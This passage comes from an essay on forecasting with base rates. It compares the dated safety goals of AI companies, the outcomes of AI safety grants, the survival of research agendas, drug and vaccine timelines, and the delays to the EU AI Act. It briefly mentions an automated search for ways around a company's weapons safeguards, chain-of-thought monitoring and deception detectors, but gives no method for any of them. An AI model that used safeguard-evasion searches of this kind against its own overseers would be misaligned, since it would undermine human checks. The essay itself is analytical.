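In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal, due by 1 October, was to assess its models' alignment using methods that included interpretability, which had to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is far less ambitious than detecting most problems, since a single finding that behavioral tests had missed might be enough. Even so, *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company had only "moderate" confidence in the interpretability part, compared with "high" for the rest.

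On 19 October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, included interpretability evidence. It did not say whether this evidence had added anything to behavioural tests, although the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that it sometimes does. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal, and the current list in Anthropic (2026) has no dated alignment goal to replace it. Amodei's goal is still open, with a few weeks left on the stricter reading of "by 2027" and about a year on the looser one. In the October update, Anthropic claimed nothing close to detecting most problems with interpretability, so it looks almost certain to miss the stricter deadline.

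Anthropic did better on several other goals in its archive:

| Goal | Set in 2026 | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Inventory for a highly secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May 2026 | Finished 30 September, with less work on physical security than planned |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | Finished by 30 September |
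| Automated search for ways around its weapons safeguards | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |
| Alignment checks, including interpretability | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |

The automated search had the clearest test. Anthropic promised a system that could match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find ways past its safeguards. It compared the two on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, and the system did better on 23 and tied on one. Anthropic had been only moderately confident about this goal too, but it finished 87 days ahead of its 316-day schedule.

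The inventory took 181 days instead of the planned 43, an overrun of 321%. Anthropic had moved the target date to September after deciding to put the staff on other security work first. The inventory met that later date, much as the Abilene data centre met its most recently announced one.

Anthropic's goals as a whole will probably have worse results than these. Anthropic archives a goal only after completing or substantially changing it, so a goal that is falling behind stays on the current list. Anthropic also grades its own work and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports, chose goals that it considered "ambitious but achievable".

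### Resources and commercial demand

The three larger goals differed in almost every way that might affect success:

| | Superalignment | Research intern | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of success | Outside researchers are convinced | OpenAI's own measurements | "Most" problems, with no agreed count |
| Time allowed | 4 years | 11 months | 20 or 32 months |
| Who controlled the resources | Executives outside the team | The executives who set the goal | The chief executive who set the goal |
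| Commercial demand | Mostly for other uses of the same chips | Strong | Mixed |
| Result | Team disbanded after 10 months | Met | Open |

Control of resources mattered because a leading AI company can always find another use for its chips. According to OpenAI's figures from August 2026, new security rules for its Astra model cut the chips allocated to certain Astra training work by 59% in a week, and similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. The Superalignment team had to compete with such uses every quarter. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win. He stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman, who returned within days.

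Leike had seen an advantage in staying out of the market. He told Filan that a chatbot that gives up some ability for safety may lose customers, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to the people who built it. This also meant that no customer was waiting for the result. The research intern, by contrast, uses the same kind of coding agent that OpenAI sells, so work on the product also advanced the goal of building the intern. The commercial pressure was strong enough to worry some of the people responsible for it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on the weekend OpenAI announced the intern, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

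Commercial demand both helps and hinders interpretability. Amodei hoped to sell it to businesses such as mortgage lenders, which must legally explain their decisions. But Anthropic warned in February 2026 that applying interpretability to a new model might take longer than the time available before release, and the company loses sales with every week of delay.

### Failed research and withdrawn support

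A funder who asks whether OpenAI will solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027 should score Superalignment as a failure, but the project provides almost no evidence about whether a well-supported team could solve the problem in four years. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a patient moves away ten months into a trial. They record that the patient was alive at ten months and treat the case as censored rather than counting it as a death.

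A forecaster can keep the two questions apart by estimating them separately:

chance of success = chance that support lasts × chance of success if it does

A longer deadline gives researchers more time to solve a problem, but it also gives the company more time to withdraw its support. Suppose a company has a 20% chance each year of withdrawing support from a safety team, and a team with full support has a 30% chance of reaching its goal (both figures are invented). Support has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of lasting four years, so a four-year project has about a 12% chance of success. An eleven-month project has a 24% chance, because support is 81% likely to last that long.

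Lack of support and failed research are not fully independent, since executives are more likely to stop paying for work they think is failing. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work should rely heavily on testing the models then under development, which suggests they had doubts about Superalignment's approach. But in December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources also said the team had been short of chips from the start, before anyone could have judged its results. Lack of support therefore explains the team's end better than failed research does, although the research might well have failed later.

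Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, had the time and computing power to test sparse autoencoders properly. The method did worse than simpler ones, and the researchers themselves decided to cut back their work on it. A forecaster can count this as a technical failure, but only of the method in its current form. Anthropic's retired alignment goal is harder to classify, because the company said only that it wanted to reflect on which goals work best for alignment.

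### Why these goals do not give a success rate

Only two of the three goals have a known or nearly certain result, and OpenAI met one of them. One success in two is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. OpenAI also set both goals under the same chief executive, and both are well known because of how they ended. A goal that a company met two months late, or dropped without anyone resigning, would have attracted much less attention.

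The intern goal also had a shorter deadline, an easier test, the full support of the executives and a product to sell. Any of these could explain the difference in outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that AI companies meet their capability goals and neglect their safety goals. Anthropic finished one safety goal early, an automated search for ways around its safeguards. That goal had a short deadline and a clear test, and the company controlled everything it needed. This suggests that the deadline and the support matter at least as much as whether the goal concerns safety, but it is a single case.

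The outcome of OpenAI's March 2028 goal will distinguish between some of these explanations. The executives and commercial demand are the same as for the intern goal, but OpenAI allowed itself 29 months instead of 11, and a "true" automated researcher would have to do the planning that agents hardly did in 2026. Meeting the first date is some evidence that OpenAI will meet the second, but much weaker evidence than if the second goal only required more of the same work, as Waymo's next five cities did.

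## Results of funded AI safety projects and of research in other fields

OpenAI's and Anthropic's goals are too few and too well known to give a success rate. A fund's list of grants is more useful, because the fund draws it up before anyone knows which projects will succeed. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers what became of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019.

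### Twenty-three small grants

Sempere left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and searched the web for results of the other 23. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
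| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 met or beat expectations and six others had little information available. The success rate is 65% (11 of 17) without those six, 48% if they all failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Including the five grants that Sempere did not assess would widen the range to 39–79%.

Sempere mentions "a 30 to 40% success rate" in the summary without explaining it. That range is lower than any figure for the 23 grants in the table. Its upper end is close to the 41% of the money that went to the 11 successes, so Sempere may have meant the share of dollars, not of grants. Anyone who quotes only the summary will start from a rate well below the one the table supports.

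The six missing results are probably not all failures. Sempere at first tended to treat silence as a bad sign, but followed up on some of the grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six grants were also larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000, so they matter even more when estimating how much of the money was well spent.

Eleven successes in 17 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 38% to 86%, and better records would not make the sample larger.

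The standard of success was also fairly loose, because Sempere compared each project with what one could have expected of it. He published only two assessments, to avoid embarrassing people whose projects had failed. One grant gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected", but acknowledged that the videos' value probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is hard to measure. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. It was still running, so Sempere rated it as successful as expected.

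Neither of these grants paid for research, and the Moscow centre was not an AI safety project. The range of 48% to 74% therefore covers a mixed set of small, speculative grants, and nobody outside the fund can work out a separate rate for safety research. Sempere noticed that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed had done much better than the others. Under Salmon's rule this would be a good reason to divide the class, but Sempere gives no figures for the two groups.

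Failures are hard to find partly because few people write about them. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) is an exception. Its author ran a programme in which participants were to spend up to five weeks on the hardest part of AI alignment. The programme drew 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs, but much of it went wrong, largely because of what the author calls fixable mistakes. The mistakes may well have been fixable, but a forecaster should still count the programme as a failure, since the next organiser will make mistakes too.

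### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants

When Open Philanthropy staff recommend a grant, they can attach predictions to it, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a certain milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 743 as true or false, and 382 of those (51%) had come true.

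The 51% depends on which predictions the staff chose to make, so it is not the success rate of the grants. One investigator gave a 20% chance that scientists would deliberately infect volunteers to test a Covid-19 vaccine by July 2022. If investigators had made more predictions this unlikely, a smaller share would have come true, even if the grants had done just as well. Open Philanthropy also encouraged its staff to make predictions about their worries, so some of the predictions that came true may describe bad results.

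The same data are better evidence of how far to trust a funder's stated confidence.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Events happened about as often as the staff expected, except in the last row, where only five of eight predictions came true. If each had really had a 95% chance, three or more would have failed only about 0.6% of the time, so some overconfidence is likely. The sample is far too small to show how much, so 63% is not a reliable estimate of how often near-certain predictions about grants come true.

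Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. The staff scored 0.217, only 13% better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, even though they had investigated every grant.

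A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have a poor Brier score. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tosses will land heads. Open Philanthropy's staff could separate likely events from unlikely ones, but not very well. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected this was because they made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes, without gathering much information. The staff's Brier score was close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers scored in a large forecasting tournament, though the questions were different.

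These results may be too favourable, since the person who made a prediction usually scored it too and could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt. The scored predictions are also not a random sample. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, often because staff were waiting to see whether to renew the grant. If the grants that staff consider renewing tend to go better than the rest, leaving out their predictions makes the results look worse.

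Prieto gives no separate figures for AI. The published examples include promises by food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, an organisation's plans to hire analysts, and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. When a funder gives an AI safety project a 70% chance of reaching a milestone, these data are a reason to take that estimate fairly seriously, but they provide very little evidence of how often such projects achieve their goals.

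### Which research agendas survive?

A research agenda is a line of research with a shared aim and method, usually spanning several papers and teams. A small team has published a list of active AI safety agendas every year since 2023, including *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The later lists also name agendas that had produced nothing public that year, and they put agendas known to be inactive in a "Graveyard" section. These lists seem to offer a way to estimate a base rate for survival, by counting how many of the agendas listed in 2023 were still active in 2025.

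The count depends on what it means for an agenda to survive. These are five agendas from the 2023 list:

| Agenda in 2023 | 2024 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of aligned agents (the "learning-theoretic agenda") | Active | Active |
| Reading a model's written reasoning to supervise it (Anthropic) | No public results | Active as "chain of thought monitoring" |
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | Name in the Graveyard | Its method of using weak models to supervise strong ones is active |
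| Interactions between language models (a group in Prague) | In the Graveyard | Related work on groups of AI systems is active elsewhere |
| AI that imitates human reasoning (Conjecture, a London company) | Active under a new name | No public results |

Only the first of these five agendas survived under its own name, but the ideas behind four of them continued somewhere. The examples are hand-picked, so neither count is a base rate, and a full count would also depend on how survival is defined. When the first list came out, its editor remarked that the live agendas had changed completely over the previous five years, at least when counting specific agendas instead of broad themes.

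The lists also change too much from year to year to compare directly. The 2024 list had many entries built around a particular person or group, while the 2025 list mostly sorts work by type of solution. A researcher's entry could therefore disappear even if their work continued unchanged. *Methodology*, which explains how the team compiled the 2025 list, describes the list's categories as specific to that year and warns that a paper's or researcher's absence is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

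The list linked to about 300 papers and posts in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count only to about 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. The entries also need checking, since one reader complained that the 2025 list credited an organisation with three papers under titles that do not exist, although the links led to real work.

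Even a perfect count would measure only whether people kept working on an agenda. An agenda can end because it failed, because its funding stopped, or because it answered its question. It can also continue when its methods don't work very well. The 2025 list's entry on sparse autoencoders and similar methods is one of the longest, with 44 papers and posts, although simpler tools had done better in Google DeepMind's tests. An agenda's survival is some evidence that researchers still find it promising, but they may also continue because they know the method and can easily publish on it.

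### When a successful project may not help

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a more basic criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers did so much to make AI more capable that the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers at OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from written examples. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

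If a forecaster had been asked in 2017 whether this research would produce models that follow instructions, the correct answer would have been yes. It is much harder to judge whether the research made AI safer. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead. Ngo thinks the comparison between the two models refutes this. The comparison is good evidence that the method made a better product, but not that companies would have been slow to find another way. Christiano and Ngo disagree about what would have happened without the research, which a record of finished projects cannot settle. Ngo also declines to claim with confidence that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

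Ngo wants researchers to aim for deep scientific understanding and turn down work whose benefits depend on clever arguments about its consequences. In the comments, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that this would restrict which questions researchers may ask and so hold back science. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026) accepts much of Ngo's diagnosis but argues that new norms will have little effect unless the field also deals realistically with power and money. The end of the Superalignment team supports that view, since the team had a clear goal but could not get the chips OpenAI had promised.

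A researcher from the Prague group in the table raised a problem that applies to counting results. In 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models better at acting on their own, but decided not to write them up because they might speed up AI development. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. If the group was right about the danger, keeping quiet was one of the more useful things it did that year, but a reviewer searching the web, as Sempere did, would have found no sign of it.

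### Drug development and basic research

Medicine has much better records than AI safety, because companies have to register most clinical trials and regulators either approve a drug or don't. The American trade group BIO and two partners analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Passed to the next stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: is it safe in a small group? | 52% | 8% |
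| Phase II: does it seem to work in patients? | 29% | 15% |
| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 58% | 52% |
| Application to the regulator | 91% | 91% |

The last column is the product of the rates for the remaining stages. For a drug entering Phase I, it is 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91, or about 8%. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo (2019) estimated 13.8% using other data and a different way of tracing each drug through its trials. The method of counting can nearly double the base rate, even in a field with good records.

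The stage matters more than the method, since a drug in Phase III is more than six times as likely to be approved as one in Phase I. Kahneman was right to ask Fox about teams at the same stage as his own, and a funder should likewise compare a safety project with others at its stage. AI safety research has no formal phases, but a technique that has worked once on a small model seems closer to Phase I or II than to Phase III. Drugs fail most often in Phase II, because it is often the first real test of whether the idea works in patients, and sparse autoencoders had problems at a similar point.

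Projects funded by the European Research Council (ERC), which supports ambitious basic research, have a far more encouraging record. In the ERC's first review of finished projects, published in 2016, independent scientists judged that 21% of the 199 projects they assessed had led to a scientific breakthrough and another 50% to a major advance. Most of the others had made a smaller contribution.

A success rate of 71% is about nine times the rate for new drugs, but this does not mean that basic research is nine times as easy. The ERC turns down roughly nine applicants in ten, so its projects start from a strong position. It also uses a more generous standard. A biologist who sets out to explain one disease and discovers something important about another has made a major advance, but a company whose drug fails to treat the intended disease usually gets no approval for it. (There are exceptions.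 Pfizer was testing sildenafil for chest pain when it noticed the side effect that made it famous as Viagra.)

The right record therefore depends on how the forecaster words the question. For the team of four with a three-year grant to build a detector of deception in AI models, the ERC's reviews and Sempere's grants are reasonable starting points for predicting whether the funder will be glad it paid for the work. The drug record is a better guide to whether the detector will work reliably on new models. A forecaster could give the first outcome a 60% chance and the second 10% without contradiction. The funder should decide which of the two it wants to predict before looking up any rates.

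### Covid-19 vaccines

Forecasts based on past records can also be far too pessimistic. Esther Pronker and colleagues (2013) estimated that a vaccine takes 10.7 years on average to get from laboratory testing to the market, and that a candidate has a 6% chance of getting there. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, so a forecaster who added 10.7 years would have expected a vaccine in late 2030. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after the genome was published.

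| Reference class | Time taken | Forecast from January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average vaccine | 10.7 years | Late 2030 |
| Mumps vaccine, the usual example of a fast one | About 4 years | Early 2024 |
| Vaccine against the new flu strain of 2009 | About 5 months | June 2020 |

The last class would have been the closest, although few people would have chosen it. Flu manufacturers update an existing vaccine, so in 2009 they did not need large trials to show that the new one prevented disease. The makers of the first Covid-19 vaccines also started with a general method of delivering genetic instructions to cells, and earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown them which protein to target. But no regulator had approved a vaccine of this type, so they still had to run large trials.

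The 6% figure was also misleading because it is the chance that one candidate succeeds, while the public wanted to know whether any would. Developers had 115 candidates by April 2020. If each had an independent 6% chance, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.94¹¹⁵, or 99.9%. The candidates were not independent, because most targeted the same protein, but the chance of at least one success was still far above 6%. Similarly, a funder who expects each of its AI safety projects to fail can reasonably expect at least one to succeed, provided that they don't all depend on the same idea.

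Much of the usual 10.7 years is waiting time. Companies normally finish one phase before paying for the next, and build factories only when they expect approval. In 2020 governments paid for the factories in advance, and developers overlapped the phases. The pandemic also made the trials faster, because a trial has to continue until enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people reached the 170 cases used in its final analysis less than four months after it started. If the virus had been ten times rarer, a trial of the same size would have taken about ten times as long.

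Some forecasters allowed for these differences. Anthony Fauci, head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, repeatedly said in early 2020 that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. His inside-view forecast was much closer than the historical average. The first emergency authorisation came slightly earlier than he forecast, and full American approval came slightly later, in August 2021, 19 months after the virus's genome was published.

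The search for an HIV vaccine shows that not every such forecast can be trusted. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. More than forty years later there is still no approved vaccine. An important difference from Covid-19 was visible early on. Most people who caught Covid-19 recovered, so the immune system could defeat the virus and a vaccine only had to prepare it. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so a vaccine had to provide a form of protection that natural infection does not produce. Money and urgency can remove waiting time, but they are much less likely to produce a result when nobody knows whether a solution exists.

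AI safety seems to contain both kinds of problem. Building tests, running experiments and checking a model for known flaws could speed up as vaccine trials did, especially if AI systems do most of the work. Past research times therefore probably overestimate how long these tasks will take. AI may also shorten the search for new ideas, as it has in mathematics, so even the slow record of basic research could be too pessimistic. But vaccine developers had a clear test because they could count the infections in each group. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a method will keep a much more capable AI system safe, and faster research does not by itself provide one.

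## The EU AI Act: planned dates and actual dates

A law takes effect on the date in its text unless legislators change it, so it can't run late the way a tramway or a research project can. The European Union (EU) nevertheless postponed the most demanding rules in its AI Act by 12 to 16 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

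### The timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times so that companies and governments can prepare. Many of its obligations concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank decide on a loan. Others are safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate, as in robot-assisted surgery.

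The planned dates below come from the original law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The current dates come from the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that parliamentary researchers updated in October 2026.

| Part of the Act | Planned start | Current start | Months from August 2024 |
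|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 6 |
| Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 12 |
| Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 24 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 24, now 28 (+17%) |
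| A scheme for supervised testing of AI in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 24, now 36 (+50%) |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 24, now 40 (+67%) |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 36, now 48 (+33%) |

The amendment also added a ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

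The slippage for high-risk systems could still grow, because neither of the new dates has arrived and the EU could move them again. The percentages are also very different when measured from November 2025, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay. A company still preparing then had eight and a half months until the rules for stand-alone systems were due, so an extra 16 months almost tripled the time it had left.

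The rules that started on schedule were not fully put into practice at first. Nobody could fine the developer of a general-purpose model under the Act until a year after the rules for those models began to apply. The provisions on national oversight also applied from August 2025, yet the amendment's preamble lists the late creation of national authorities among the reasons for the delay. For a forecaster, whether a rule will "apply" by a certain date may therefore be a very different question from whether anyone will enforce it.

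Sources give different dates for the amendment's adoption. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026. But according to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council of member governments followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the text on 8 July. The Official Journal is the better authority, and 8 July is the date in the law's title. A bet on adoption by the end of June would have won only if its terms counted the votes, rather than the signing, as adoption.

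### Ten subjects and one published standard

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, among other things, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. If a company follows a standard, regulators presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. A company may comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what would satisfy a regulator, which usually costs more.

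On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. It was more than a year before the Act became law. The expected delivery date then moved several times:

| Date of statement | Who made it | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission | April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | 2026 |
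| June 2025 | Commission | 31 August 2025 |
| September 2025 | The committee writing the standards | First standards in the second half of 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Last quarter of 2026 |

Nobody following the work could have taken the third row's deadline of 31 August as a serious forecast. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the standards bodies had already said in April that the work would run into 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) mentions that CEN and CENELEC had warned in September 2024 of "significant delays", yet gives them only ten more weeks. A new official deadline may be a legal formality, so a forecaster should ask the people doing the work when they expect to finish.

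By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published a harmonised standard on only one of the requested subjects, quality management. That standard took about 41 months from the first request instead of the planned 23, an overrun of 78%.

A forecaster could have expected much of this delay. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, drafting a harmonised standard took 3.1 years on average in 2024, or 4.4 years if the drafters started from an international standard. The Commission had allowed 1.9 years, even though the subject had little established practice to write down. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee explained that the standards were the first of their kind and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard. Both are good reasons to expect drafting to take longer than average.

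CEN and CENELEC partly blame the Commission, whose consultants check each draft against the law. They point out that standards without these checks take only 2.6 years. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the checks if the Commission tends to request standards on more contentious subjects, and CEN and CENELEC have an interest in sharing the blame. Even without the checks, 2.6 years of work from May 2023 would have ended in December 2025, too late for the April deadline.

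CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced in October that a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, members would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. The measures may save months, but they also show how a standards body can improve its punctuality by publishing a less finished document. Rail Net Denmark similarly stayed close to its budget while delivering less than planned.

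### Late standards and political pressure

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, also presented the changes as a way to simplify the rules and help European companies compete. In July the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson answered that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one, at least for high-risk systems.

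Late standards explain fairly well which of the Act's rules the EU postponed. The general-purpose rules did not depend on harmonised standards, and they started on time. The amendment did not change the start date for fines either. Instead of standards, the Commission relied on a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the rules applied. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Political pressure alone does not explain the postponements, since Mistral and other developers disliked the general-purpose rules too.

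The Commission originally proposed starting the rules for stand-alone systems six months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council removed the condition and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. This gave companies certainty, but the rules will now start that day even if the standards aren't finished, unless the EU changes the law again.

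However, late standards did not force the EU to postpone anything. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are missing, and in April 2025 a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer companies temporary alternatives. The EU had also started applying a similar law, its medical devices regulation, in May 2021, two months before the Commission published the first list of harmonised standards under it.

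Parts of the amendment have nothing to do with standards. It weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The most likely explanation for the delay is that late standards created a real problem and the political mood made postponing the rules more attractive than using a temporary substitute for the standards. We cannot tell from the evidence whether the EU would still have postponed the rules if fewer politicians had been worried about competitiveness.

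### The classes available in 2024

Suppose a forecaster had asked in August 2024 whether the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would start two years later. The most familiar comparison was the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Like the AI Act, it applied across the whole economy, carried large fines and gave companies two years to prepare. It started as planned on 25 May 2018, although many member states had not yet passed the national laws meant to accompany it. The EU's two big laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, had also started on schedule.

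Three other EU laws had each started a year later than planned. MiFID II, which regulates trading in shares, bonds and derivatives, started in January 2018 instead of January 2017 because regulators and firms needed more time to build the data systems it required. The EU moved the medical devices regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 so that hospitals and manufacturers could concentrate on Covid-19. It moved cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, such as phones and smart watches, from August 2024 to August 2025 because the harmonised standards were late.

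All three delays were exactly 12 months, although the planned waits were different lengths. This makes sense because legislators set a new date and tend to choose a round interval, whereas a builder's delay can be any length. Adding a fixed number of months is therefore probably better here than adding a percentage. Applying MiFID II's 40% slippage would have put the stand-alone rules in May 2027, which is further from their current date than adding 12 months would have put them.

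| Reference class | Planned wait | Actual wait | Forecast for stand-alone systems | Forecast for products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 24 months | 24 months | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| MiFID II | 30 months | 42 months | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Medical devices | 36 months | 48 months | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Radio equipment | 30 months | 42 months | August 2027 | August 2028 |
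| Standards requests | No single plan | 4.4 years from request to approval | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| Date now in the AI Act | | | December 2027 | August 2028 |

The last of these classes uses Commission figures, reproduced by CEN and CENELEC, which put the average time to produce a harmonised standard at 6.1 years. The first 1.7 years pass before the Commission adopts its request, which it did for the AI Act in May 2023. Counting the remaining 4.4 years from then gives October 2027. If the high-risk rules had to wait for standards that took the average time, they would start at about that date. This is only two months before the date the EU eventually chose for stand-alone systems, but ten months before the one it chose for products.

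The Commission published this average in June 2025, in the evaluation summarized in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), so no forecaster could have used it in August 2024. Earlier evidence was rougher and mixed. In July 2024 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) complained of "significant delays" in the approval of standards, but the European Commission's *Standardisation* reports that a 2016 evaluation had found no major problem overall in how the EU's law on standards was working. A forecaster who relied on that evaluation would have had little reason to expect a long delay.

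Three of the six earlier laws slipped, which gives a base rate of 50%. The three that kept their dates, the GDPR and the two platform laws, mostly required companies to change their own conduct, while the three that slipped also needed technical standards, new data systems or outside certifiers. Under Salmon's rule, this difference is a reason to divide the class rather than rely on its average, and the high-risk rules clearly belong with the laws that had these additional needs. If the division were unrelated to delay, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of perfectly separating the three delayed laws from the three punctual ones.

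That figure overstates the evidence because it assumes that someone chose the groups before seeing the results. Also, the medical devices regulation first slipped because of a pandemic, not missing standards, though the EU later gave older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because there were too few certifiers. The six laws are also well-known examples rather than a representative sample. A sound base rate would need a list of every EU law with a deferred start date, including the many obscure ones that began on time.

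The radio equipment rules were the closest match, since the EU had postponed them for the same reason that it later gave for the AI Act. They were on record by the end of 2023. They also show that the forecast has two steps:

chance of delay = chance that standards are late × chance that the EU postpones the rules if they are

In August 2024 a forecaster might have put the chance of late standards at 90%, because the schedule for writing them was so short. The chance that the EU would then postpone the rules is harder to estimate. It had postponed the radio equipment rules when standards were missing but had let the medical devices regulation start without them, which suggests something like 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 45% chance of a delay caused by late standards, and other causes would add a little more. These reference classes justified much more doubt about the planned dates than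 the GDPR alone did, though none justified confidence that the rules would be delayed.

Like Fox and the curriculum teams, specialists who discussed the standards at the time sometimes knew the relevant history but did not apply it to the date in question. In spring 2025 the newsletter adamleonsmith described earlier delays to standards for medical devices, radio equipment, machinery and cement, where one revision had taken more than a decade. It called the AI delay part of "a well-established pattern" and mentioned claims that the Commission was considering postponing the Act, but still described the Act as on track to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026. This forecast, published without a probability, was wrong.

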